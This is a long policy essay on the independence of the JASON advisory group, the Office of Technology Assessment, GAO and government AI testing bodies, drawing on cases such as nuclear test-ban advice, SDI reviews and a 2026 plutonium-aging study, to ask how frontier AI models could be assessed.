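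They then proposed an alternative to the bombing, a barrier of electronic sensors, mines and aircraft across the enemy's supply routes. McNamara built a version of it, but supplies kept getting through. It is hard to be objective about one's own invention, so an assessor takes a risk in moving from judging a programme to designing its replacement. In 1971 the Pentagon Papers revealed JASON's part in the war, and protesters confronted members at their universities.

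The following year's study began because JASON's own members were alarmed. According to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, war games by RAND and others had suggested that nuclear weapons might help the American side, and a JASON member had heard a senior officer say that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". Four members, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, wrote a classified analysis arguing that the guerrillas offered few good targets, while American bases would be very exposed if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons in response.

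"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia", a 1967 JASON study, is better evidence of independence than of impact. Its four members chose the question because it frightened them, whereas an ordinary contractor answers the question in its work statement. President Johnson stopped a military plan to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam in 1968, but it is unclear whether the study influenced him. The study also considered the political effects of using the weapons, which is hard to reconcile with JASON's rule against policy advice. A technical finding that a weapon would do more harm than good to the side using it is close to a policy recommendation.

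### Weapons that nobody may test

JASON's clearest effect on policy came from its work on nuclear testing. In 1995 the Clinton administration was negotiating a worldwide test ban, and some officials wanted the treaty to allow small explosions so that the laboratories could check aging weapons. A JASON team that included experienced weapon designers found that the United States could have high confidence in its existing weapons, and that small tests would add little unless the government continued them indefinitely.

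That August President Clinton decided to seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, and he signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Finkbeiner credits the study with allowing the administration to sign. This may be slightly generous, because the directors of the weapons laboratories had also assured Clinton that they could maintain the weapons without tests. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

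The 1995 study is mixed evidence of JASON's independence. Its finding was unwelcome to those in the Pentagon and the laboratories who wanted to keep testing. But the Energy Department sponsored the study, and its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, already favoured a test ban.

Later studies on the same subject were less convenient for the department, which wanted to design a new bomb, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. One of JASON's reviews helped end that plan. In 2009 the group studied the alternative, refurbishing existing warheads. The summary that the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis published in *JASON LEP Study* (2009) reported no evidence that aging and refurbishment had increased the risk to certification, the yearly judgement that the warheads will work. Lewis thought this should rule out replacing warheads. JASON also gave the laboratories findings they could use, praising their work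 and raising the concern that unstable programmes were causing them to lose expertise.

Congress has trusted JASON's reviews enough to make funding for some nuclear programmes depend on them. This gives JASON a needed customer outside the agencies.

### DARPA's three candidates

In late 2001, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) told JASON to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer as members. DARPA had held the group's contract for decades and supplied nearly half its budget. JASON refused because the three did not meet its scientific standards, and DARPA cancelled the contract.

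DARPA's stated reason was that JASON focused too much on physics and could not adjust to the world after the Cold War. Roy Schwitters, a physicist and JASON member, told Physics Today that this was "nonsense" because the group had been adding biologists, chemists and computer scientists. Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated* counted 19 non-physicists in a group of about 50. By that count, physicists still dominated, as DARPA said, but Schwitters was right that the group was changing. Neither point is a reason for DARPA to pick the new members itself.

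Three people could hardly have taken over a group of 50, but if JASON had accepted one sponsor's candidates, the other sponsors could have asked for the same. JASON would then have slowly become another panel of official appointees. It refused, and almost shut down as a result. According to AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002), Congressman Rush Holt wrote to colleagues in March 2002 that a decision was needed by April 1 for the spring meeting to take place.

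The Pentagon's office of the director of defense research and engineering, which sits above DARPA, rescued JASON by signing a $3.3 million contract on May 10 to fund the group to the end of the year. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) quoted JASON's chairman, Steven Koonin, who said the group had about 15 studies to work on. JASON kept its right to choose members because a more senior official wanted its advice, much as McNamara's office had once protected RAND.

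### The contract that ended in 2019

Seventeen years later, the same part of the Pentagon chose not to renew JASON's contract. It had begun arranging a new five-year contract in November 2018 and had asked for bids. On March 28, 2019, days before the old contract expired, it cancelled the competition and offered to pay for one study instead. Other agencies would no longer be able to order JASON studies through the Pentagon. The public learned of this on April 9, when Jim Cooper, a Democratic congressman, raised it at a hearing.

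The Pentagon told Defense News that its needs had changed, it now required only one study, and this arrangement made the most economic sense. Some outsiders saw the decision as an attack on independent advice. Aftergood saw it as part of a wider trend, noting that the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee. Others doubted that JASON mattered so much. A former intelligence official had come across one JASON study in more than a decade of work and thought its findings "didn't really represent reality". Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, asked who had used the studies and whether policymakers could understand them.

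These questions are fair, and they were hard to answer because JASON didn't track its results. No public evidence links the cancellation to a particular finding. An agency can lose interest in an adviser without having a grievance, and the effect on the adviser's budget is the same either way.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, stepped in. In June 2019 it gave MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract, without competition, for JASON studies of cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions and the aging of plutonium. Only NNSA could use the contract, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). The $5 million is about half of CAISSI's yearly budget.

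In May, members of Congress from both parties and both chambers asked the Pentagon to find JASON a permanent home. The defence authorization act signed on December 20 ordered the Pentagon to restore a single contract that other agencies could use, and required NNSA to commission a JASON study of a planned warhead, the W87-1. Defense Daily reported in January 2020 that NNSA was extending its own JASON contract for up to a year in the meantime.

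The Pentagon complied reluctantly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*, it requested no money for JASON in its next budget, so the House added $3 million for overheads. By December 2020 the Pentagon was planning a competition for the administrative work that MITRE did for JASON. The contract returned to the Defense Department, and JASON's 2026 plutonium report still has MITRE's address on its cover.

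Even if a law forces an agency to keep a contract open, officials may still ask poor questions or ignore the answers. The Federation of American Scientists made this point in 2019, arguing that it was useless to compel an indifferent office to sponsor JASON when other agencies wanted the group. JASON's members had tenure, but the group relied on a single Pentagon office to reach all its other customers. When that office lost interest, the intelligence agencies and civilian departments also lost their usual way of ordering studies.

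### The plutonium study of 2026

A pit is the plutonium core in the first stage of a nuclear weapon, which explosives crush to start the reaction. The plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, though the metal partly repairs itself. Enough damage might stop the weapon from working. The government stopped making pits on a large scale when it closed its factory at Rocky Flats, Colorado, in 1989, and NNSA is now spending tens of billions of dollars to start again at Los Alamos in New Mexico and Savannah River in South Carolina. How fast pits age therefore matters a great deal to NNSA's budget.

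JASON reviewed the evidence on the plutonium pits in nuclear weapons in 2006 and concluded that most types had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". The pits in today's weapons are roughly 37 to 48 years old, according to Spaulding and Asplund's 2026 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*.

In 2019 a Senate committee wanted another review. The subject was too large for one summer, so JASON wrote a short letter report, which NNSA (2020) later sent to the Senate. JASON saw no impending problem but complained that the laboratories had given research on aging too little priority. It also urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", because some pits would be eighty years old by the time the factories were rebuilt.

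That sentence has been useful to NNSA ever since. When JASON wrote the letter in November 2019, it depended on a short contract from NNSA and did not know whether it would get another. There is no sign that this affected its advice. The reasoning about construction times is sound, and the letter also criticised NNSA's laboratories. But procurement rules exist to prevent this kind of situation, and losing the contract would have hurt JASON more than it would have hurt its members.

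In 2021 NNSA began a ten-year research plan on aging. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* put the plan's cost at about $1 billion. In the fiscal year 2024 energy and water appropriations act, Congress ordered a full JASON study of the plan's results and remaining work. JASON did the study in 2025, and its unclassified summary is dated March 25, 2026.

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reported that some effects of aging began to appear after 2010, in both stockpile-age plutonium and artificially aged samples. Its main finding was that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the problems seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". JASON expected the research to produce updated assessments by 2030 if NNSA funded and organised it properly. It wanted more subcritical experiments, which test plutonium without a nuclear chain reaction. It also warned that some statistical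 analyses of old data were risky and needed rigorous outside review.

JASON's overall recommendation was that NNSA must give priority to those experiments, "along with establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" to deal with future aging. This is more cautious than the 2019 letter, but JASON still recommended building the capability.

The public could not read any of this for months. A marking on the cover restricted the summary to NNSA and its contractors because it contained "critical technology". The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the pit programme, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act. On July 15 NNSA sent a copy with every line of the findings blacked out (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*, 2026). NNSA marked the redactions with exemption 5, which protects the government's internal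 deliberations, although the cover had given a different reason for the restriction.

The timing made it worse, because NNSA was taking public comments on the environmental impact of pit production only until July 16. Lawyers for groups suing over the programme had asked for the summary ten days before that deadline and believed that NNSA had been holding it since the end of 2025, according to SRS Watch's *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026). The date on the summary suggests a shorter delay, although its distribution marking is from January. NNSA released the whole summary on August 7 but has withheld the full report, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026).

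NNSA's motive is unclear. The Union of Concerned Scientists asked in July whether the agency was suppressing a result that ran counter to its programme. But the summary partly supports the programme, so hiding it for that reason would be odd, and ordinary official caution could also explain the redaction. The agency released the text three weeks later, which suggests that secrecy had never been very important. Other departments have also withheld unclassified JASON reports. In 2019 the Agriculture Department refused to release one on estimating crop production, and DARPA refused to release one entitled "Counterspace".

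Opponents of the factories then read more into the summary than it contains. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) said the summary showed little or no change since 2006. But JASON described effects that scientists had not seen in 2006, and the summary gives no lifetime in years, so it neither confirms nor withdraws the old figure of a century. The *Bulletin* introduced the essay by Spaulding and Asplund by claiming that elite scientists say the problem "doesn't exist", which goes well beyond "aging slowly".

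NNSA also has an argument that doesn't depend on pits failing soon. Fretwell (2026), in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans*, reported that the agency interprets the study differently from its critics. In its 2020 letter to the Senate, NNSA accepted all of JASON's 2019 findings and said it would reuse some old pits and make others, because the performance of older ones remained uncertain. In its 2026 draft environmental statement, it added that reused pits would keep aging and could not support new safety features. Congress has also required NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said in 2021 that nobody could prove the old pits would fail or that they would work, and that making new ones would remove the doubt.

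Mason is right that a factory takes too long to build for the government to wait until the first failure. NNSA expects to finish the Savannah River plant between late 2031 and mid-2035. But some doubt will always remain, so his argument would justify almost any factory at almost any price. JASON's finding makes it harder to argue that aging requires great haste. It doesn't settle how many pits the country needs, which depends on what weapons it wants. The important experiments are also late. According to a December 2025 letter from Senator Warren's office, two of the machines for them were delayed until 2030 and 2033.

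JASON remained free to reach a finding that could be awkward for its sponsor, but could not publish it. A determined advocacy group obtained two pages from NNSA after the public's chance to comment had passed.

### Could JASON assess a frontier model?

In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON reviewed the state of AI research and its possible military uses for the Pentagon, and distinguished AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, humanlike abilities (Federation of American Scientists, 2017). JASON thought AGI was a small field with more publicity than results, and wrote that most computer scientists considered warnings of an existential threat uninformed.

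The report also warned that engineers had no good way to verify or explain what neural networks do, which would be a serious problem in a weapon. That warning has held up well, but the report's dismissal of general intelligence, which many AI specialists shared, has not. Five months after the report appeared, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

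At the end of 2017 JASON wrote another study, on AI in health care, for the Department of Health and Human Services. JASON does not appear to have published an assessment of a frontier model, though it may have done classified work on one.

JASON's background in physics is probably not the main obstacle. When it needed to understand biological weapons in the 1990s, it recruited biologists and taught physicists to sequence DNA. By 2011, only half its members were physicists. Physicists also move into AI fairly easily, as Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic did.

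However, AI specialists would be harder to recruit than biologists. Many university researchers cannot get clearances, and others advise AI companies or own shares in them. JASON could turn away those with company ties, as it did the executives in 2002, but then it might have few members who had worked on the newest systems.

JASON's calendar is a bigger problem. Congress ordered the plutonium study in March 2024, and JASON finished the summary two years later. The delay did little harm because plutonium changes over decades. But even at the slower of UK AISI's two estimated rates, the length of the cyber tasks a model can finish would grow eightfold in that time. An ordinary summer study is much quicker, but an assessment of a model released in September would have to wait until the members gathered in June, unless they agreed to meet specially. The dispute over Fable 5 broke out in June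 2026, when JASON usually convenes, but governments can't count on that timing.

JASON's experience is more relevant to questions that stay open from one model to the next. For thirty years it has judged whether nuclear weapons will work when explosive tests are not allowed, using computer models, laboratory measurements and old test results. AI assessors face a similar difficulty when a model behaves safely in every test and they have to decide how much confidence that justifies. JASON's warning about risky statistics in old plutonium data could apply to many AI benchmarks. Its members could examine such reasoning without worrying about the next contract. But they would need the original test results, and they would depend on CAISI or the developers for them, just as they depended on NNSA's laboratories for plutonium data.

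## What does the Office of Technology Assessment's record show?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed after 21 years, when the majority in Congress changed. It had already survived a long quarrel with an angry administration. Its formal position had looked much safer than JASON's because it belonged to Congress, a statute defined its work, and both parties supervised it.

Congress created OTA because the executive branch employed nearly all the government's experts. Under the original bill, the president would have appointed four of the eleven members of its board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, counted the other members who might side with the president and concluded that Congress would lose every disagreement by seven to four. The House then gave all the voting seats to members of Congress (Kunkle, 1995, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*).

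### A board that neither party controlled

Six senators and six representatives sat on OTA's board, with three from each party in each chamber. They appointed a director for up to six years and could remove the director sooner. Committee chairs and the board could request studies, as could the director after consulting the board. When a chair requested a study, OTA also wanted the committee's senior minority member to agree, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*. OTA's reports set out several policies and their likely consequences, but OTA could not recommend one.

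OTA was therefore not free to choose its subjects, though it could reach its own conclusions fairly freely. Its second director, Russell Peterson, consulted more than 5,000 outsiders and drew up a list of large subjects for the office to examine. Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator on OTA's board, objected to a proposed study of population growth that mentioned contraception. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half.

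Peterson did win a more important argument, over who chose OTA's staff. In the early years, board members had placed their own aides there. In 1977 a Republican board member quit, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy was running the office alone, which Kennedy denied. Peterson insisted on choosing his own staff, even after a senator threatened to halve the budget. JASON later took the same stand when it rejected DARPA's three candidates.

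OTA had a small permanent staff, which Congress capped at 130 for fiscal 1978 and at 143 from fiscal 1985 until the office closed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. OTA got most of its specialised knowledge from contractors and outside panels, and drew on perhaps 2,000 experts a year. A typical panel had 12 to 20 members from science, industry, labour and consumer groups, and as many as 100 other people might review a draft. Contractors wrote many of the early reports, but permanent staff wrote most of the later ones, so more of the knowledge stayed in the office.

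OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its budget rose from about $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. The 1995 budget was worth roughly $33 million in 2019 prices, more than three times what CAISSI receives.

Some of OTA's work clearly affected legislation. In 1983 OTA found no scientific support for using the polygraph to screen employees, and Congress restricted such screening five years later. Shuger's *How to revolutionize Washington with 140 people* also attributes the end of a tax credit for saving energy in industry to OTA's finding that the credit had almost no effect on what companies did. But most reports were less influential, and some of the best results are hard to count because they were bills that Congress decided not to pass.

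### A right to information but no laboratory

The statute let OTA request information directly from any executive agency and required the agency to supply it. The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which took at least one vote from each party because the parties had equal numbers. OTA apparently never issued a subpoena.

The same statute forbade OTA to operate laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. The ban had little effect on the polygraph study, because OTA only had to judge experiments that other researchers had already published. It would matter much more for frontier AI, where OTA would have to judge a developer's account of a new model from documents.

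A revived OTA could demand CAISSI's results and ask why CAISSI had stopped publishing them. It could probably also hire a contractor to run tests, since the statute gave it broad power to contract for its work. It is less clear whether OTA's own staff could test a model on rented computers, because the law dates from 1972 and a lawyer could reasonably call such a system a test facility. OTA's right to information did not extend to companies. Its board could subpoena a developer's test records, but its power to demand "books, papers, and documents" does not obviously include a working model. Congress would have to change the statute for OTA to do pre-release testing.

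### Ashton Carter's paper on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would eliminate the threat of nuclear missiles. The proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. OTA commissioned a paper on SDI's most ambitious part, lasers and other beam weapons in space, from Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Carter had worked for OTA and would become defense secretary in 2015.

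*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) concentrated on shooting down missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when their engines are burning and they have not yet released their warheads and decoys. The American MX missile burned for three minutes, but studies for the Pentagon had shown that a missile of about the same size could finish burning in less than one minute if it carried a quarter less payload. It would then burn out inside the atmosphere, which some beams cannot penetrate. The Soviet Union could therefore defeat some very expensive weapons by redesigning its rockets.

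Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. He was more cautious about a limited defence, which might protect some American missiles or complicate a Soviet attack, and set out arguments on both sides. His conclusion about a perfect or near-perfect defence was reasonable, but it came close to the kind of policy recommendation that OTA was supposed to avoid.

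On June 4, 1984, Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft asked OTA to withdraw the paper, which the Pentagon said contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". The SDI programme's study team, Los Alamos National Laboratory and three prominent scientists led by Robert Jastrow had all written detailed criticisms of it.

OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former Pentagon undersecretary. All three praised the paper and advised Gibbons not to withdraw it. This account comes from *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner 1984), a paper critical of OTA written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, so it is unlikely to be biased in OTA's favor.

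Warner objected that none of the reviewers sympathised with SDI, and Townes had opposed it publicly. Carter had also thanked Kent in the acknowledgements for help with the research, so Kent was not new to the paper. The reviewers were well qualified, but their verdict would have been more convincing if Gibbons had included a supporter of missile defence and someone with no connection to the paper.

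Carter had co-chaired a forum on space defence for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme. OTA might have balanced this through its usual procedures, but it skipped most of them for this paper. There was no advisory panel, and the board did not review the paper. The board did not have to approve the money either, because the paper cost $29,700 and the director could spend up to $30,000 without asking. Two senators, one from each party, had wanted the paper in time for a hearing in April 1984. OTA met the deadline, but it had no panel to share responsibility for the conclusions when the Pentagon attacked them. OTA's own advisory council later told Gibbons that it was dissatisfied with the study.

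### The charge of leaking secrets

Critics also accused Carter and Peter Sharfman, his supervisor at OTA, of publishing secrets. Both had high security clearances, and Carter had spent three days at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory learning about its X-ray laser. Carter wrote that an unclassified paper could give an adequate picture because the important physics was well known and the weapons were still too vaguely defined for secret details to matter.

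According to Warner, the two men showed a draft to an Army official, who told them it contained sensitive material belonging to the Energy Department and the SDI office. They published it without formal clearance from either. The FBI said it could not investigate without a request from OTA's board or one of the agencies concerned. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to ask because it would have had to publicly identify the sensitive passages and admit confusion in its own security offices.

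Kunkle's history says the charges "did not hold up". That seems a fair description of the result, since nobody established that the paper had revealed a secret. But the informal check was careless for such a sensitive subject, and OTA soon began drafting a standard clearance procedure with the Pentagon. The accusation long outlasted the dispute. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) reports that a Republican congressman cited the Heritage paper at a hearing in December 2019, 24 years after OTA closed.

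### Three missing chapters

OTA published a fuller report on missile defence in 1985. It was more balanced than Carter's paper but still offered SDI's supporters little hope. Congress then ordered a classified study, with a public version, of whether the system could work and survive an attack. This time OTA used an advisory panel with strong opinions on both sides. The panel included executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, MITRE's president, scientists from the weapons laboratories, and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had left an SDI advisory group because he thought nobody could make the system's software trustworthy.

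OTA gave Congress the classified report at the end of August 1987, but the public version did not appear until May 1988. In the preface to *SDI* (1988), OTA complained that the Pentagon's bureaucracy had turned "very slowly—when [it] turned at all". The SDI organisation, whose programme the report examined, helped to break the deadlock by working with OTA on a complete version that both considered unclassified. The Defense Department still refused to release the last three chapters, which covered ways an enemy might defeat or attack the system.

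OTA argued that an adversary would learn nothing new from those chapters and that withholding them stifled public debate. The Pentagon had a legitimate concern, since a good list of a weapon's weaknesses can help an enemy even if each item is already public. But its own scientists in the SDI office had agreed to the text. OTA printed the missing chapters' tables of contents and put their main conclusions in its summary. Readers could therefore learn that OTA doubted the system would survive an attack but could not check its reasons.

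The remaining chapters gave supporters some encouragement. OTA praised "impressive technical achievements" and wrote that, under optimistic assumptions, a system might be ready between 1995 and 2000. It might destroy anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to "a modest fraction" of them. But OTA also saw a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically when first needed, because nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The Los Angeles Times headline, "Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work", was much blunter than the findings justified. The article itself noted that OTA had not ruled out a highly effective defence someday.

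### Was OTA right?

Later evidence mostly supports Carter's judgement about beam weapons. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, published its own study. Gwynne reports in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that the panel's findings cast doubt on the case for quickly deploying even simple defences. Supporters of the defences complained that the panel had gone beyond its subject. Representative Henry Hyde circulated a claim that it had overestimated by a factor of 30 the electric power the weapons needed. According to Physics Today, which has close ties to the society, the disagreement was actually over a factor of two.

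By then the SDI organisation had changed its plans and was emphasising kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it, as the short-term approach, according to Physics Today's *Reviewers and Authors Comment on Report* (1987). This fits Carter's doubts about lasers, but it doesn't settle whether a limited defence would work. In the spring of 1988 a panel of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (1988) advised replanning even the first phase as a series of steps.

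Almost everybody qualified to judge these weapons had a stake in some of them. A press clipping from the period, held by the Reagan Library (2025), describes a study in which Livermore researchers doubted the near-term prospects of space-based interceptors. John Pike, a critic of SDI, welcomed the result but pointed out that Livermore worked on lasers, which competed with interceptors for money. OTA had no stake in any of the weapons, which gave it an advantage over both the laboratories and the contractors.

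The United States never deployed the system Reagan described. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), which supports the programme, accepts this but credits it with developing technology for today's missile defences and space systems. Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman, has said that reading OTA's work could have saved taxpayers $25 billion. His estimate assumes the research produced almost nothing, a stronger claim than OTA made.

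The fact that no system was deployed is also weaker evidence that OTA was right than it seems. OTA's reports gave Democrats arguments for cutting the budget, and the Soviet Union collapsed before the first phase was due. Nobody built the software that OTA expected to fail, so its prediction was never tested. President Trump revived the idea of interceptors in space in 2025, and the debate over limited defences continues. Carter's narrower claim, that no foreseeable technology could take away the Soviet Union's power to destroy American society, has held up well.

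### Why Congress closed it

Republicans, who had promised to cut Congress's own spending, won both chambers in November 1994 for the first time in forty years. OTA closed at the end of September 1995. According to *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), OTA's staff rushed to finish 60 to 65 reports that year, compared with about 50 in a usual year. They had to abandon several others, including one on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and small states.

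The official reason for closing OTA was duplication. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, conceded that OTA had done good work but argued that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. Critics, sometimes including Democrats, had made this argument since 1972.

The claim that other agencies were already doing OTA's work is the weakest of the explanations for its closure. The House voted to transfer OTA's functions to the Congressional Research Service, but the Senate's appropriations committee objected that the two bodies worked so differently that a merger would badly damage the service, and the transfer never happened. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002. If these agencies had already been doing OTA's work, one of them could have taken over its unfinished studies in 1995.

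The complaint that OTA was slow had more substance. A full assessment usually took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, said reports often arrived after Congress had made its decisions. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, admitted that this sometimes happened, but said staff gave testimony and interim reports when members asked. Many of OTA's subjects also came before Congress repeatedly, so a report that missed one bill could inform the next. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, for example, members of Congress looked for OTA's old reports on biological weapons.

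With frontier AI, two-year studies would suit only questions whose answers change slowly, such as who should pay for a model's failures. But slowness does not explain why Congress closed OTA, since it could have ordered shorter studies instead. Members also praised the National Academies as an alternative, although the Academies' reports often took even longer.

Many Republicans thought OTA was a liberal organisation, and the SDI reports were their main example. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". This resentment probably made OTA an easier target, though Republican leaders seldom gave it in public as a reason for closing the office. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, when the quarrel was at its worst, and kept paying for the office. In 1995 Hyde, who had attacked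 the physicists' study of SDI, spoke for a plan by Amo Houghton, a fellow Republican, to save most of OTA's budget and staff.

Budget symbolism best explains why OTA was closed when it was. OTA's $22 million budget was about 1% of what Congress spent on itself, so closing it saved very little. But it let the new majority show that it would abolish a whole agency in its own branch before asking others to make cuts. Some conservatives had tried to end OTA's funding in 1993, when Democrats still had the majority, and failed.

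### Did neutrality protect OTA?

The political scientist Bruce Bimber gave the best-known account of OTA's behaviour in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), arguing that OTA was neutral mainly because this was the best way to survive. An expert who works for a president answers to one person and does well by supporting that person's policy. OTA answered to many committees, two chambers and two parties, and a report that pleased one of them could lead another to cut its budget. OTA could be useful to all of them by setting out options without choosing one.

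Bimber's argument fits much of the record. OTA was, or at least appeared, most partisan when individual board members could place their aides on its staff, and it gained respect after that practice ended. According to Kunkle, it also largely avoided highly contentious subjects after the SDI affair, though not immediately, as the 1988 report shows. The argument offers some hope to anyone designing an AI assessor, because it suggests that a body can have strong reasons to be fair even if its employees have political opinions.

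But neutrality did not save OTA in 1995. Many people tolerated the office because it was neutral, but few had a reason to fight for it. Gibbons, by then President Clinton's science adviser, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Ordinary members could not request full assessments, and the large group of new Republicans hardly knew the office existed. Its defenders on the board had some influence, but the committee chairmen who had ordered most of its reports had just lost their posts.

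A second powerful customer had protected RAND, but everyone OTA answered to drew on the same small legislative budget, and one vote could end its funding. GAO faced similar pressure in the same period. It had published a report on letters in which the physicist Edward Teller promoted the X-ray laser to the White House, and a Democratic congressman demanded a retraction. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reports that GAO refused. GAO was much larger than OTA and Congress needed its audits every year, so closing it would have been far harder than closing OTA.

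### What GAO took over

Congress first asked GAO to replace some of OTA's work in 2001, when it set aside up to $500,000 for a trial. GAO studied the use of fingerprints, face recognition and other biometric methods at the border, and consulted 35 outside experts through the National Academies. Outside evaluators thought GAO "did a very good job", according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group. The evaluators also warned that auditing and technology assessment need different cultures.

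A 2004 bill would have given GAO a technology office with its own budget and a congressional board like OTA's, but the bill failed. GAO continued to produce technology assessments, averaging about one a year, while OTA at its height published 20 to 30 reports annually. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 GAO assessments from 2002 to April 2020, and Physics Today counts 18 in a slightly shorter period.

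In January 2019 GAO set up a larger Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 people. About two years later the team had more than 100, but they also audited federal science programmes and advised committees, so the team's size doesn't measure how much technology assessment GAO does.

The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments on how to organise themselves, reviewed Congress's needs in October 2019. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser. The reviewers had not evaluated reviving OTA, because Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO, so Physics Today overstated the result when it described the review as a rejection of that option. One reviewer, Michael McCord, told members that bringing OTA back would not be a terrible idea,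 but doubted that support for it would last.

Congressional committees had 38% fewer staff to read technical reports in 2015 than in 1981. A better assessment of an AI model would do Congress little good if nobody on the committee receiving it had time to understand it.

That year the House approved $6 million to begin restoring OTA. The final budget law gave OTA nothing and added $40 million to GAO's budget, partly for more scientific staff. Congress never repealed OTA's statute, so it could reopen the office by appointing a board and funding the work. This would be quick, but the statute would still bar the office from running laboratories and allow only a narrow list of people to request studies.

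GAO has since applied its methods to AI. In 2021 it published a framework for holding federal agencies accountable for the AI they use, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. In April 2025 it assessed the environmental and human effects of generative AI and found that companies generally did not report details of their energy and water use. The 2025 assessment is the sort of broad, public study that OTA used to write. GAO does not appear to test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

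GAO has replaced part of what Congress lost. It can produce careful assessments, and its head serves for 15 years, much longer than OTA's director did. But the president nominates the head, subject to Senate approval, and presidential nomination was one reason Brooks distrusted the original board in 1972. Gene Dodaro's term as head ended in December 2025, under a president whose spending decisions GAO had been investigating. GAO's size does not fully protect it from cuts either. House appropriators proposed cutting its budget roughly in half in 2025, although the final law kept it about level.

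GAO has no equivalent of OTA's bipartisan board, whose approval of a study made it harder for either party to dismiss the result as the other's idea. GAO's technology work also lacks a law of its own, and critics say it offers fewer policy options than OTA did. McCord told Congress that GAO is designed to look backward. This makes it harder for GAO to anticipate what the next AI models will do, but is much less of a problem for checking whether CAISI tested the last ones properly, because GAO already has a legal right to examine federal agencies' records.

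## How have governments' own AI testing bodies fared?

CAISI is mainly responsible for the testing that GAO could check. The US and British governments announced CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, within days of each other in November 2023, and both began by testing models from the same companies. Three years later, UK AISI has about eight times as much money as CAISI, which has no permanent director.

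Ministers and officials set up both bodies by administrative decision rather than dedicated legislation, so a later government can rename them or change their work without asking the legislature. Both governments have done so.

### The American center under two presidents

The center began as the AI Safety Institute, which followed from President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, which works on measurement and standards and has very little power to punish companies. Companies are more willing to show NIST their secrets as a result, but they also risk little by refusing. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser who had worked on Biden's order, became the first director in early 2024. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office.

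In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the body's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He shifted its focus further towards national security and foreign models, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington policy group. He also made it the companies' main point of contact with the federal government for testing.

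Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026 that the renamed center had continued testing and had published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek. Observers had expected the center to promote AI rather than examine it. In July it joined UK AISI in a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which trailed the leading American models at cyber tasks. These findings are weak evidence of the center's independence, because an administration that wants American AI to win welcomes them. UK AISI's participation is a better reason to trust the Kimi results.

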